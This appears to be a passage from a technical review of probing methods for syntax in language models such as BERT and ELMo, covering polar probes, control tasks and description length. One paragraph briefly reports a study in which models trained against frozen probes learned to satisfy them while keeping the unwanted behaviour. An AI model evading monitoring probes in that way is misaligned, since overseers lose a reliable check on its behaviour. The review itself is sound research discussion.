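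The advantage was largest for long sentences and for probes with few dimensions. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that ordinary structural probes on models with 7 billion parameters also do worst on long and deep links. Coenen and colleagues' construction may explain why the advantage was largest with few dimensions, since a Euclidean probe needs another dimension for every word. With enough dimensions, squared Euclidean distance can reproduce any tree, which weakens the argument that trees need curved space. The higher scores give reason to doubt that BERT's syntactic layout is exactly Euclidean, but both probes stop improving at about 64 dimensions, and neither comes near 100%.

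### Reading the type of a relation from its direction

The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so a distance probe cannot distinguish *The cat chases the mouse* from *The mouse chases the cat*. Depths do not distinguish them either, because subject and object are both one link below the verb.

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, found that the structural probe's space contains information about types of grammatical relations as well as distances. They subtracted each dependent's transformed vector from that of its head and plotted the differences. These formed clusters that largely matched the treebank's relation labels, although the probe was trained without those labels.

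*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) turns this observation into a training target. Its Polar Probe keeps the structural probe's error for distances and adds a second error for directions. For any two links, with difference vectors $s$ and $s'$, the second error is

$$\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - t\big)^2, \qquad t = 1 \text{ for the same relation, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

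so that all subject links should be parallel, and subject links should be at right angles to object links. To classify a new link, the researchers compare its direction with the average direction of each relation. The closest average gives the type, and the sign of the cosine shows which of the two words is the head.

They measured success by the AUC, the probability that two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types, so chance is 50%.

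| Space | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Model's raw vectors | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar Probe on an untrained model | 50 |

Fitting only the distances makes the link types harder to read than in the raw vectors. The raw score is probably high because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech form clusters, so a link between a verb and a noun already has a typical direction. But part of speech can't explain everything, since subjects and objects are both usually nouns attached to verbs.

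At layer 16, the Polar Probe found the right link, head and relation for 70.2% of words in the larger BERT, 60.6% in Mistral 7B and 62.9% in Llama 2 7B. BERT did best despite being older and much smaller, probably because, unlike the two decoders, it processes the words on both sides of a given word.

The two errors conflict. In *big red ball*, both adjectives depend on *ball* through the same relation. The distance error is smallest when their links are at right angles, because the adjectives are two links apart. The direction error is smallest when the links are parallel, which would put both adjectives on the same point. No matrix can minimize both errors, so an exact polar code for all trees is impossible. In practice, the compromise seems to lower accuracy very little, since the Polar Probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's.

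In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to meaning. They wrote short texts that describe family trees, metro maps, objects on a grid, the order of numerical variables, and people who help or follow each other. One text might describe a ball that is left of the plane and below the shirt. Related things tend to be mentioned close together, so each text ends with a list of all the names in a fixed order, and the probe uses only the vectors from that list. In a decoder, these vectors can also contain information from the whole description, because the list comes after it.

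They also changed the error to depend only on the order of the distances, so squaring them makes no difference. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and true distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80 on new structures, and the correlation for relation types was between 0.50 and 0.70. Both correlations were near zero in a model with random weights.

Scores fell as the structures grew. For metro maps and social interactions, adding two names more than halved the score for relation types. Names that had not appeared in training also reduced the scores considerably. Diego-Simón and colleagues accept that a polar code cannot represent some relations exactly, such as being a sibling, since one person can have several siblings who are also siblings of each other.

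### One syntactic space for many languages

Chi and colleagues tested whether multilingual BERT, which learned from text in 104 languages, lays out syntax in the same way across languages. If each language had its own layout, a structural probe trained on French would be useless for Arabic. They used treebanks in eleven of the languages. The table gives UUAS in per cent for the language at the top of each column. The baseline is the higher of two scores, one from linking each word to the next and the other from a BERT whose layers have random weights.

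| Probe trained on | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.4 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 44.2 | 54.9 |
| The same language | 80.1 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| The ten other languages | 68.9 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| All eleven | 75.9 | 77.6 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 74.1 |

Probes tested on a language absent from their training data improved on the baseline by about 70% as much, on average, as probes trained on that language. The figure ranged from about 86% for Latvian to 32% for Chinese. The languages therefore share much, but not all, of their syntactic layout in this model.

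Two further tests support this reading. Chi and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces that the separate probes found, and probes transferred better between languages whose subspaces were closer (a rank correlation of 0.78). They also checked whether the shared part is just word order, using French, which puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that almost always use one order recovered French adjective links about equally well in both orders. They did slightly better on adjectives after the noun, whichever order the training language used.

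### Other annotation schemes and theories of grammar

Hewitt and Manning's trees follow the Stanford Dependencies, an older annotation scheme, and most later studies use Universal Dependencies. Annotation schemes can disagree even about simple sentences. In Universal Dependencies, the root of *The chef was tired* is *tired*, with *chef* and *was* attached to it. Other schemes make *was* the root, with *chef* and *tired* attached. The two trees share two of their three links, so if a model's vectors reproduced the second tree perfectly, their UUAS against the first would be 67%.

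The distances in the two trees differ by at most one link, so Hewitt and Manning's argument for fitting distances holds here, but UUAS still counts the disagreement as an error. White and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kuznetsov and Gurevych, which found that the choice of scheme may affect probing results, and acknowledge that their own experiments cover only one scheme. Training the same probe on two schemes would show which is easier to recover, but the difference might not come from the model. For instance, the scheme with more links between neighbouring words would have a higher baseline.

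Chen and Chin went beyond dependency schemes and looked for a structure that Universal Dependencies doesn't contain. In Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a grammar builds sentences in *phases*, stretches of structure that become inaccessible, except at their edge, once they are complete. Chen and Chin compared three kinds of question:

- *What did she see him eat?*
- *What did she expect him to eat?*
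- *What did she think he ate?*

The word *what* crosses one phase boundary on its way to the front of the first question, two in the second and three in the third. But in the dependency trees that Chen and Chin assume, *him* or *he* is always one link from the verb of eating and two from *what*. A probe that measured only tree distance should give the same result for all three questions.

They trained structural probes on ordinary treebank sentences and applied them to 1,000 such sets of questions in 13 models. The distance from *what* to the pronoun was greater in the third question than in the first in every model, as expected from the number of boundaries. The distance from the pronoun to its verb was less predictable. Compared with *him eat*, it was longer in *him to eat* and shorter in *he ate*, in all 13 models and in most layers. The differences were modest, mostly 0.1 to 0.3 on distances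 of 2 to 3.

The word *to* separates the pronoun and verb, which could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the two words are adjacent in both *him eat* and *he ate*. The choice of main verb does not explain the pattern either, since the pronoun and verb were still closer in *he ate* than in *him to eat* when both phrases followed *expect*.

Subject-verb agreement was harder to rule out, because only *he ate* has a subject form and a verb with tense. Chen and Chin therefore kept the words the same and replaced the model's vector for the main verb with one from a matching question of another type. In 8 of the 13 models, both kinds of swap moved the two distances in opposite directions, as predicted. In the other five, at least one of the four shifts failed or reversed.

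The evidence that the probes respond to the type of clause is good, but the case for phases is weaker. Phase theory describes which operations a grammar allows, not distances between vectors, so Chen and Chin have to assume that words in the same phase lie closer together. In *he ate*, a phase boundary separates the words, which should increase the distance between them, but a larger phase contains both, which should reduce it. Nothing in the theory determines which effect is stronger, so a longer distance would have been just as easy to explain.

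Dependency grammar may also explain the result. Chen and Chin mention an analysis in which *him* is the object of the main verb and therefore two links from *eat*. They rely on an automatic parser to confirm that the distance is the same in all three questions. But the probes were trained on a treebank, and if its annotators treated such pronouns as objects, the probes would have learned to place *him* further from *eat* than *he* from *ate*. The swapped vectors would fit this explanation too, because a verb like *think* signals that the next pronoun is the subject of the lower verb. A simple test would be to count how the training treebank annotates sentences like *She expected him to eat*.

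## Probing a feature's internal constraints instead of its labels

A low error from the depth probe shows that some linear map turns a model's vectors into roughly the right depths. It doesn't show what arrangement of vectors would score perfectly, because that depends on the true trees, which nobody has a formula for. Li and colleagues see a general trade-off. Scores based on labels are clearly linked to linguistics but hard to trace to a particular geometry, whereas scores computed from the vectors alone, such as Ethayarajh's similarity between a word's vectors in different contexts, are easy to analyse mathematically but hard to connect to a linguistic property.

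To get some of both advantages, they keep the depth probe's function family but replace the true depths with rules that the depths of every tree obey:

- Exactly one word, the root, has depth 1.
- If there are two or more words, at least one has depth 2.
- No depth is skipped, so a word at depth 4 requires another at depth 3.

Any list of whole numbers that follows these rules fits some tree, since each word can attach to any word one level above it. A five-word sentence has 375 such lists, and the rules don't determine which one is correct.

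The depth probe predicts $\|Bh\|^2$, so the rules can be stated geometrically. In a perfect arrangement, the mapped words lie on spheres of radius $1, \sqrt{2}, \sqrt{3}, \ldots$ around the zero point, with one word on the innermost sphere and no sphere skipped. The labelled score does not provide this explicit description. Li and colleagues call the result the *tree topological probe*, by analogy with the properties that topologists use to characterise a space.

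The root needs a depth above 0 here. If its depth were 0, it would lie in a small ball around the origin while every other word would lie in a thin shell, and the probe might treat roots differently for that reason alone.

### Finding the nearest valid sequence

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the predicted depths for a sentence and $X$ the set of sequences that follow the rules. The new error is the mean squared distance to the nearest valid sequence:

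$$E_C(p) = \min_{x \in X} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - x_i)^2$$

Li and colleagues give two examples. The last column here adds up the squared errors without dividing by five.

| Predictions | Nearest valid sequence | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4, 4.5 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 0.94 |
| 0.8, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4, 7.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10.54 |

Only the last prediction differs, but the third word's depth changes from 2 to 3, although its prediction is still 1.8. This is because the last word can have depth 5 only if other words have depths 3 and 4. Moving the third and fourth words adds 3.6 to the total, but moving the last word reduces it by 6.

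One word's prediction can therefore change the best depth for another, and the number of valid sequences grows exponentially with sentence length. Li and colleagues use a greedy approximation. They sort the predictions, give the first word depth 1 and the second depth 2, then either repeat the previous depth or add 1, whichever is closer to the next prediction. On the first example, the method goes as follows:

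1. For 1.8, depth 2 is 0.2 away and depth 3 is 1.2 away, so the word gets 2.
2. For 2.4, depth 2 is 0.4 away and depth 3 is 0.6 away, so the word gets 2.
3. For 4.5, depth 2 is 2.5 away and depth 3 is 1.5 away, so the word gets 3.

The result is 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, with a total squared error of 2.74, nearly three times the true minimum of 0.94. Choosing 2 for the fourth word slightly reduced that word's error but prevented the last word from having depth 4. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy method is exact if neighbouring predictions in the sorted list never differ by more than 1. Here 2.4 and 4.5 differ by 2.1, so the theorem doesn't apply. They expect such gaps to be rare when the vectors encode the tree well.

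The approximation was avoidable because the nearest valid sequence can always follow the order of the predictions. A program can go through the sorted predictions and record the lowest total error so far for each possible depth. This gives the exact answer and requires fewer than 200 table entries for a 20-word sentence.

### Bounds on the labelled error

The true depths are themselves a valid sequence. For any given function $f$, the error against the true depths is therefore at least the error against the nearest valid sequence, and at most the error against the furthest one. If $L(f)$, $S(f)$ and $U(f)$ are the averages over sentences of the nearest, true and furthest errors, then

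$$L(f) \leq S(f) \leq U(f)$$

Each error may have a different best function. Let $f_S$ be the best for the true depths and $f_U$ the best for the furthest sequences. Then

$$\min_f L(f) \leq L(f_S) \leq S(f_S) = \min_f S(f) \leq S(f_U) \leq U(f_U) = \min_f U(f)$$

The labelled probe's best score thus lies between two numbers that a researcher can in principle compute without labels.

The upper number is not very useful in practice. For the first example, the furthest valid sequence is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, with a total squared error of 37.74. Li and colleagues found no simple way to construct this sequence, so they rearrange the greedy sequence's depths instead. Those depths in reverse order, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, give an error of only 17.54.

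The difference grows with sentence length. For a sentence of $n$ words, a chain in which each word depends on another, down to depth $n$, is always valid. If its depths are assigned to the words at random, the expected mean squared error is at least $(n^2-1)/12$, whatever the probe predicts, so the valid sequence furthest from the predictions has at least that error. For a ten-word sentence, the true upper bound is at least 8.25. Li and colleagues report upper bounds between 0.345 and 1.837 for layers 1 to 24 of the larger BERT, which would be possible only if typical sentences had fewer than five words. The labelled errors stayed below these numbers, but this does not follow from the proof.

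### Averaging the two bounds

Li and colleagues also try to estimate the labelled score from the two bounds. For each sentence, they define $\theta$ as the position of the labelled error between the bounds, with 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper. They conjecture that $\theta$ follows a bell-shaped distribution with density $6(x - x^2)$, whose mean is one half. They then estimate the labelled score as

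$$\min_f S(f) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\min_f L(f) + \min_f U(f)\Big)$$

They give no evidence for the distribution, and it is implausible with exact bounds. In a ten-word sentence, a position halfway between the bounds would mean a squared error above 4, so depths would typically be wrong by about two links.

Even if $\theta$ were one half for every sentence and function, the formula could be wrong, because the average of two minima can be lower than the minimum of the average. Suppose the family contains only two functions. For the first, $L = 0$ and $U = 4$, and for the second, $L = 2$ and $U = 2$. The midpoint of the bounds is 2 for both functions, so the best labelled score is 2. But the minimum of $L$ is 0 and the minimum of $U$ is 2, so the formula gives 1. The formula is correct only if a single function minimises all three errors.

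### Results for BERT

Li and colleagues tested the probes on the larger BERT with 47,136 sentences from four tasks in GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. These tasks come without syntax trees, so an automatic parser presumably produced the "true" depths. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Layer | Nearest valid | Approximate furthest | Average of the two | True depths |
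|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 5.382 | 2.711 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.536 | 0.277 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.351 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.520 | 0.272 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.347 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| 12 | 0.054 | 0.391 | 0.223 | 0.098 |
| 15 | 0.088 | 0.525 | 0.307 | 0.062 |
| 16 | 0.090 | 0.663 | 0.377 | 0.066 |
| 24 | 0.113 | 1.837 | 0.975 | 0.328 |

The error against the nearest valid sequence is lowest at layer 8. Li and colleagues put the best labelled score at layer 16, although in their exact figures layer 15 is slightly better. They conclude that the layers around 8 best encode tree structure in general. In their account, later layers, up to 16, adapt to the trees that occur in real English but encode tree structure less exactly, and the layers after 16 gradually get worse at both. Li and colleagues speculate that the last layer has limited capacity for many kinds of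 linguistic information and so depends on earlier layers to filter it.

They also infer that layers 1 to 6 encode trees without any preference for real ones, because the average of the bounds is "very close" to the labelled error in those layers. The average is within 13% of the labelled error at layers 1 to 4, but 68% too high at layer 5 and 74% too high at layer 6. Given the problems with the upper bound and the averaging, the agreement in the first four layers may well be a coincidence.

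At layers 14 to 17, the labelled error is below its supposed lower bound, which is impossible if both minima are exact. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to their approximations and perhaps to fluctuations in training. But at layer 15 the "lower bound" is 43% above the labelled error, which is a lot for a fluctuation. The labelled probe's own function would have an exact constraint error of at most 0.062 there, so either the greedy method badly overestimated the error or the search stopped before it found a function that good. The evidence that adapting to real trees has a downside is the rise in constraint error between layers 8 and 16, and some of that rise may come from the method.

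If predictions were spread evenly between whole numbers, their mean squared distance from the nearest whole number would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The errors at layers 14 to 21 are between 0.084 and 0.094, so the predictions at these layers are no closer to whole numbers than they would be by chance.

A different problem with the low errors in early layers is that a function could achieve them without using syntax. A flat tree, with one word at depth 1 and all the others at depth 2, obeys every rule. These measurements include the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a sentence, so a function could score almost perfectly by giving the start marker a squared length of 1 and everything else a squared length of 2. Something like this probably explains the error of only 0.039 at layer 0, where the vectors contain no information from neighbouring words.

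The results for RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, make this explanation more likely. Its constraint error is lowest at layer 0, before any layer has processed the sentence, and rises from 0.008 there to 0.145 at layer 1. But its labelled error is highest at layer 0, at 0.991, so a low constraint error does not necessarily mean that the model encodes trees well.

### The same problem in a probe for truth

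Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already met a similar difficulty. They append both "yes" and "no" to a question and fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Instead of labels, they use the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 1. A probe that always answers one half obeys this rule, so they add a second term that penalises uncertainty:

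$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

The second term rules out the constant answer but does not single out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the minimum by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. If $p^+$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $p^-$ is the reverse, both terms are zero. They also added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly. Schouten and Bloem (2025) reformulated the method in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* so that the result no longer depends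 on random starting values, but an exact solution may still track the wrong feature.

The same argument applies to tree depth. Assigning depth 1 to the longest word in each sentence (the first, if several tie) and depth 2 to all the others satisfies every rule, but these depths have nothing to do with syntax. The valid sequences a probe finds then depend on which ones are easy to produce from the vectors with the given function family. A penalty for flat trees would block this solution, but many other wrong trees would remain.

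### Training a model to lower the error

Li and colleagues also used the constraint error to change BERT. They trained the model on CoLA, a GLUE task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, with the loss

$$\text{CoLA loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{constraint error at layer } i$$

They set $\lambda$ so that the second term was about a tenth of the first. They expected gains near layer 8 and harm at layers 14 to 18, based on the layer results. The score is the Matthews correlation times 100. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that gives every sentence the same answer scores 0. Each row summarises ten runs.

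| Layer with the added term | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.34 | 1.71 | 66.54 |
| 3 | 63.90 | 2.66 | 68.73 |
| 5 | 63.90 | 1.36 | 66.04 |
| 10 | 64.87 | 2.07 | 68.47 |
| 12 to 19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 5.48 | 16.46 | 54.87 |
| 24 | 40.43 | 26.60 | 62.52 |

The gain at layer 10 is weak evidence that the added term helps. It is 1.53 points, less than one standard deviation. With ten runs on each side, a t-test gives a p-value of roughly 0.1, without correcting for the choice of the best layer out of several.

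The collapse at layers 12 to 19 is real, and Li and colleagues suggest that no setting of the weights both improves the constraint error in these layers and works well for CoLA. But a score of exactly 0 in every run also looks like a training failure. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that some runs on the larger BERT never learn their task because the error signal almost vanishes before it reaches the lower layers. CoLA is normally a stable task, so the added term must have caused the zeros, but it may have done so by disrupting training, whatever its effect on syntax. The layer 20 results also suggest a training failure, because their mean and standard deviation match nine runs at 0 and one at 54.87, so training sometimes succeeded with the same added term. Repeating the experiment with a lower learning rate and longer training,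 which stabilised BERT in Mosbach and colleagues' study, would help to show which explanation is right.

Once training rewards a low probe error, that error is no longer independent evidence about what the model encodes. BERT could lower the error by moving its vectors towards flat trees, without encoding real trees any better. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) added a frozen probe's toxicity score to a model's loss in the same way. The AUC of the probes used in training was between 0.942 and 0.958 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, while newly fitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. These differences are small and come from single runs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which models learned to satisfy frozen probes while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Refitting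 the probes throughout training largely prevented this.

A study that trains a model to reduce a geometric error therefore needs a separate test of the result. CoLA provides one for grammaticality, but its scores don't show whether BERT's vectors came to match real trees more closely. Refitting the labelled depth probe after training would show this.

Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, used actual parses instead of general rules. They added a loss that pushes the vectors for a phrase towards right angles with those for its context. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.8% on BLiMP and from 71.9% to 80.0% on SyntaxGym, two sets of grammar tests that were not part of the loss.

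Training a model both towards and away from a feature gives better evidence about cause. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) trained versions of the smaller BERT with a reward or a penalty for attention between syntactically linked words. The penalty kept the model from developing the grammatical abilities that BLiMP measures, while a reward throughout training helped early on but made the final model worse. For the constraint error, a useful control would pull the vectors' lengths towards arbitrary values instead of valid depths. If that also reduced the CoLA score to 0 at layers 12 to 19, the drop would not be evidence about trees.

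## How much of a probe's score comes from the model

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a part-of-speech probe trains on almost 40,000 labelled sentences. From these, it can learn by itself that *dog* is a noun and *quickly* an adverb, as long as it can tell which word each vector belongs to. Such a probe would do well on new sentences even if the language model had learned nothing about parts of speech. A high score can therefore come from the model's training, the probe's training or both. Researchers disagree about how to separate the two, and some doubt that the separation makes sense.

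### Static vectors and untrained layers

One check is to fit the same probe to vectors that lack what the model learned. Static vectors represent each word without its context. Vectors from an untrained model, whose layers have random weights, also contain a scrambled mixture of the neighbouring words, and the probe itself can learn something about context from that mixture.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran both checks on ELMo. Their untrained version keeps ELMo's trained input layer but has random weights above it. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A constituent is a phrase, such as a noun phrase, and a semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event, such as the person who acts.

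| Task | Input layer | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Constituent label | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |

For dependency labels, a probe scores 13.1 points higher on the trained first layer than on the input layer, but a random layer provides 9.4 of those points. A researcher who used only the input layer as a baseline would credit all 13.1 points to training. For constituent labels, the random layer provides only 1.7 points of the 10.5-point improvement, so most of it comes from training.

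The random model still uses the real ELMo's trained input vectors, which may already place nouns near other nouns, so the comparison shows only what training added above the input layer. The result also depends on how much training data the probe gets. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that untrained layers nearly matched trained ones on part of speech but fell clearly behind when the probe had fewer training examples.

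### Control tasks

Baselines change the vectors and keep the labels. Hewitt and Liang did the reverse, in order to measure how much a probe can memorise from the same vectors. They built a *control task* for part of speech in two steps:

1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.

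In the control task, *dog* might be labeled an adverb everywhere and *cat* a preposition. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can predict them on new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. It can only guess the tag of a word that was not in its training data. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for finding a word's head. They randomly assigned each distinct word to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These are the results in per cent for ELMo's first layer, with the probes' default settings.

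| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Head | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Head | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that number belongs to a version with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training.)

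Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random tags. The small gain on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech non-linearly. Even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorisation.

Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. A probe that can store thousands of random tags may still rely on a simple pattern when the vectors contain one.

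Hewitt and Liang then tried to make probes more selective. Reducing a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on part of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. With dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, selectivity was 4.1. For heads, the bilinear probe was still the most selective after this tuning, and only the probe with two hidden layers was more accurate. Selectivity is hard to compare between the two tasks, though, because memorizing one of three rules per word for heads is easier than memorizing one of 45 tags for part of speech. This may explain why selectivity for heads is near zero.

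Comparisons between layers have a similar problem. The table gives results for the linear and bilinear probes in per cent. The untrained layer again uses ELMo's trained input vectors.

| Vectors | Part of speech | Selectivity | Head | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

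Layer 2 barely beats the untrained layer on part of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because the probe can identify words more easily in the untrained layer and in layer 1, and uses them as a shortcut, while on layer 2 it has to rely more on what the model has learned. If so, the small gap doesn't mean that layer 2 encodes almost nothing about part of speech. This explanation is plausible, but layer 2's higher selectivity does not show that it represents part of speech better than layer 1 does. If someone made words harder to identify from layer 1's vectors and changed nothing else, control accuracy would fall and selectivity would rise, although the vectors would contain nothing new about part of speech.

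### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate how much information the vectors carry about a linguistic feature. A probe that learns the feature better gives a better estimate, so they reject the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it".

The *entropy* of a word's tag $T$ is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

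Two equally likely tags have an entropy of 1 bit. If one tag has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. The *mutual information* $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$ is the information that the vector $R$ carries about the tag $T$.

A probe supplies its own probabilities $q(t \mid r)$ in place of the true ones, $p(t \mid r)$. For one vector $r$, its expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

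$$-\sum_t p(t \mid r) \log_2 q(t \mid r) = -\sum_t p(t \mid r) \log_2 p(t \mid r) + \sum_t p(t \mid r) \log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the probe answers 0.5 and 0.5, its cross-entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is real uncertainty and 0.28 is the probe's own error. Averaging over all vectors and subtracting from $H(T)$ gives

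$$H(T) - H_q(T \mid R) = I(T;R) - \text{KL}$$

The left side is the probe's estimate of the information. It is too low by exactly the probe's error, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same equation to defend Hewitt and Liang. Cross-entropy can be low because mutual information is high or because KL is low, and they treat the second case as a probe that has learned the task. The algebra is correct, but KL cannot be negative. A well-trained probe therefore reveals information that a worse one missed, but apart from sampling error, it cannot raise the estimate above what the vectors carry. Pimentel and colleagues are right if the only question is how much information there is.

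But the answer to that question turns out to say nothing about the model. Processing cannot add information about a tag, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Some function, $\text{BERT}^{-1}$, almost certainly recovers the sentence $S$ from its vectors, so

$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms are equal. A sentence's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, in every layer and after any amount of training.

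Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured a *gain*, the information in BERT's vector beyond that in a static vector for the same word. Their static vectors came from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences. The results for four of the eleven languages show the range, with percentages given as shares of the total uncertainty $H(T)$.

| Language | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
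|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 bits (4.4%) | 0.55 bits (12.2%) |
| Korean | 0.27 bits (8.8%) | 0.36 bits (8.7%) |
| Basque | −0.06 bits (−2.0%) | 0.13 bits (3.1%) |
| Turkish | −0.13 bits (−4.2%) | 0.05 bits (1.2%) |

The gain was positive in only five languages for part of speech but in all eleven for dependency labels, where it was at most about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. The percentages make the gain look smaller than it is, because the static vectors have already removed most of the uncertainty. For English dependency labels, the static vectors leave 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what remained.

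When Pimentel and colleagues replaced fastText with word vectors that the probe had to learn from scratch, BERT was ahead in every language on both tasks. For part of speech, BERT's gain rose to between 6.9% and 31.4%. Both kinds of static vector identify the word, so in principle they carry the same information about its tag. But the probe has to learn more from a limited treebank when the vectors start from scratch, so the estimates reflect ease of learning, which the theory leaves out.

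Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks, which a lookup table with no trained weights solves. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes knowing its words. This is a fair point about speakers, but in a study of BERT it matters whether the list of nouns is stored in BERT or in the probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments do not support their claim that selectivity and gain pick out nearly the same probes. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this agreement high because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but those correlations were also low, at 0.06 to 0.18.

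### Description length

If the vectors all contain the same amount of information, they must differ in how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues left ease of extraction undefined, and Voita and Titov proposed measuring it as the length of a message. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

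In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no trained probe at first, so each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If the blocks end at positions $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

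where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

For example, take 16 words with four possible tags, sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Suppose the probe gives the true tags these probabilities:

| Block | Vectors A | Bits | Vectors B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–4 | 1/4 | 8 | 1/4 | 8 |
| Words 5–8 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 | 8 |
| Words 9–16 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
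| Total | | 14.6 | | 18.6 |

The probe eventually performs equally well on both sets of vectors, but it needs fewer examples to do so on A, so A has the shorter code. Without any probe, the message would take 32 bits. Dividing 32 by the code length gives the *compression*, which is about 2.2 for A and 1.7 for B.

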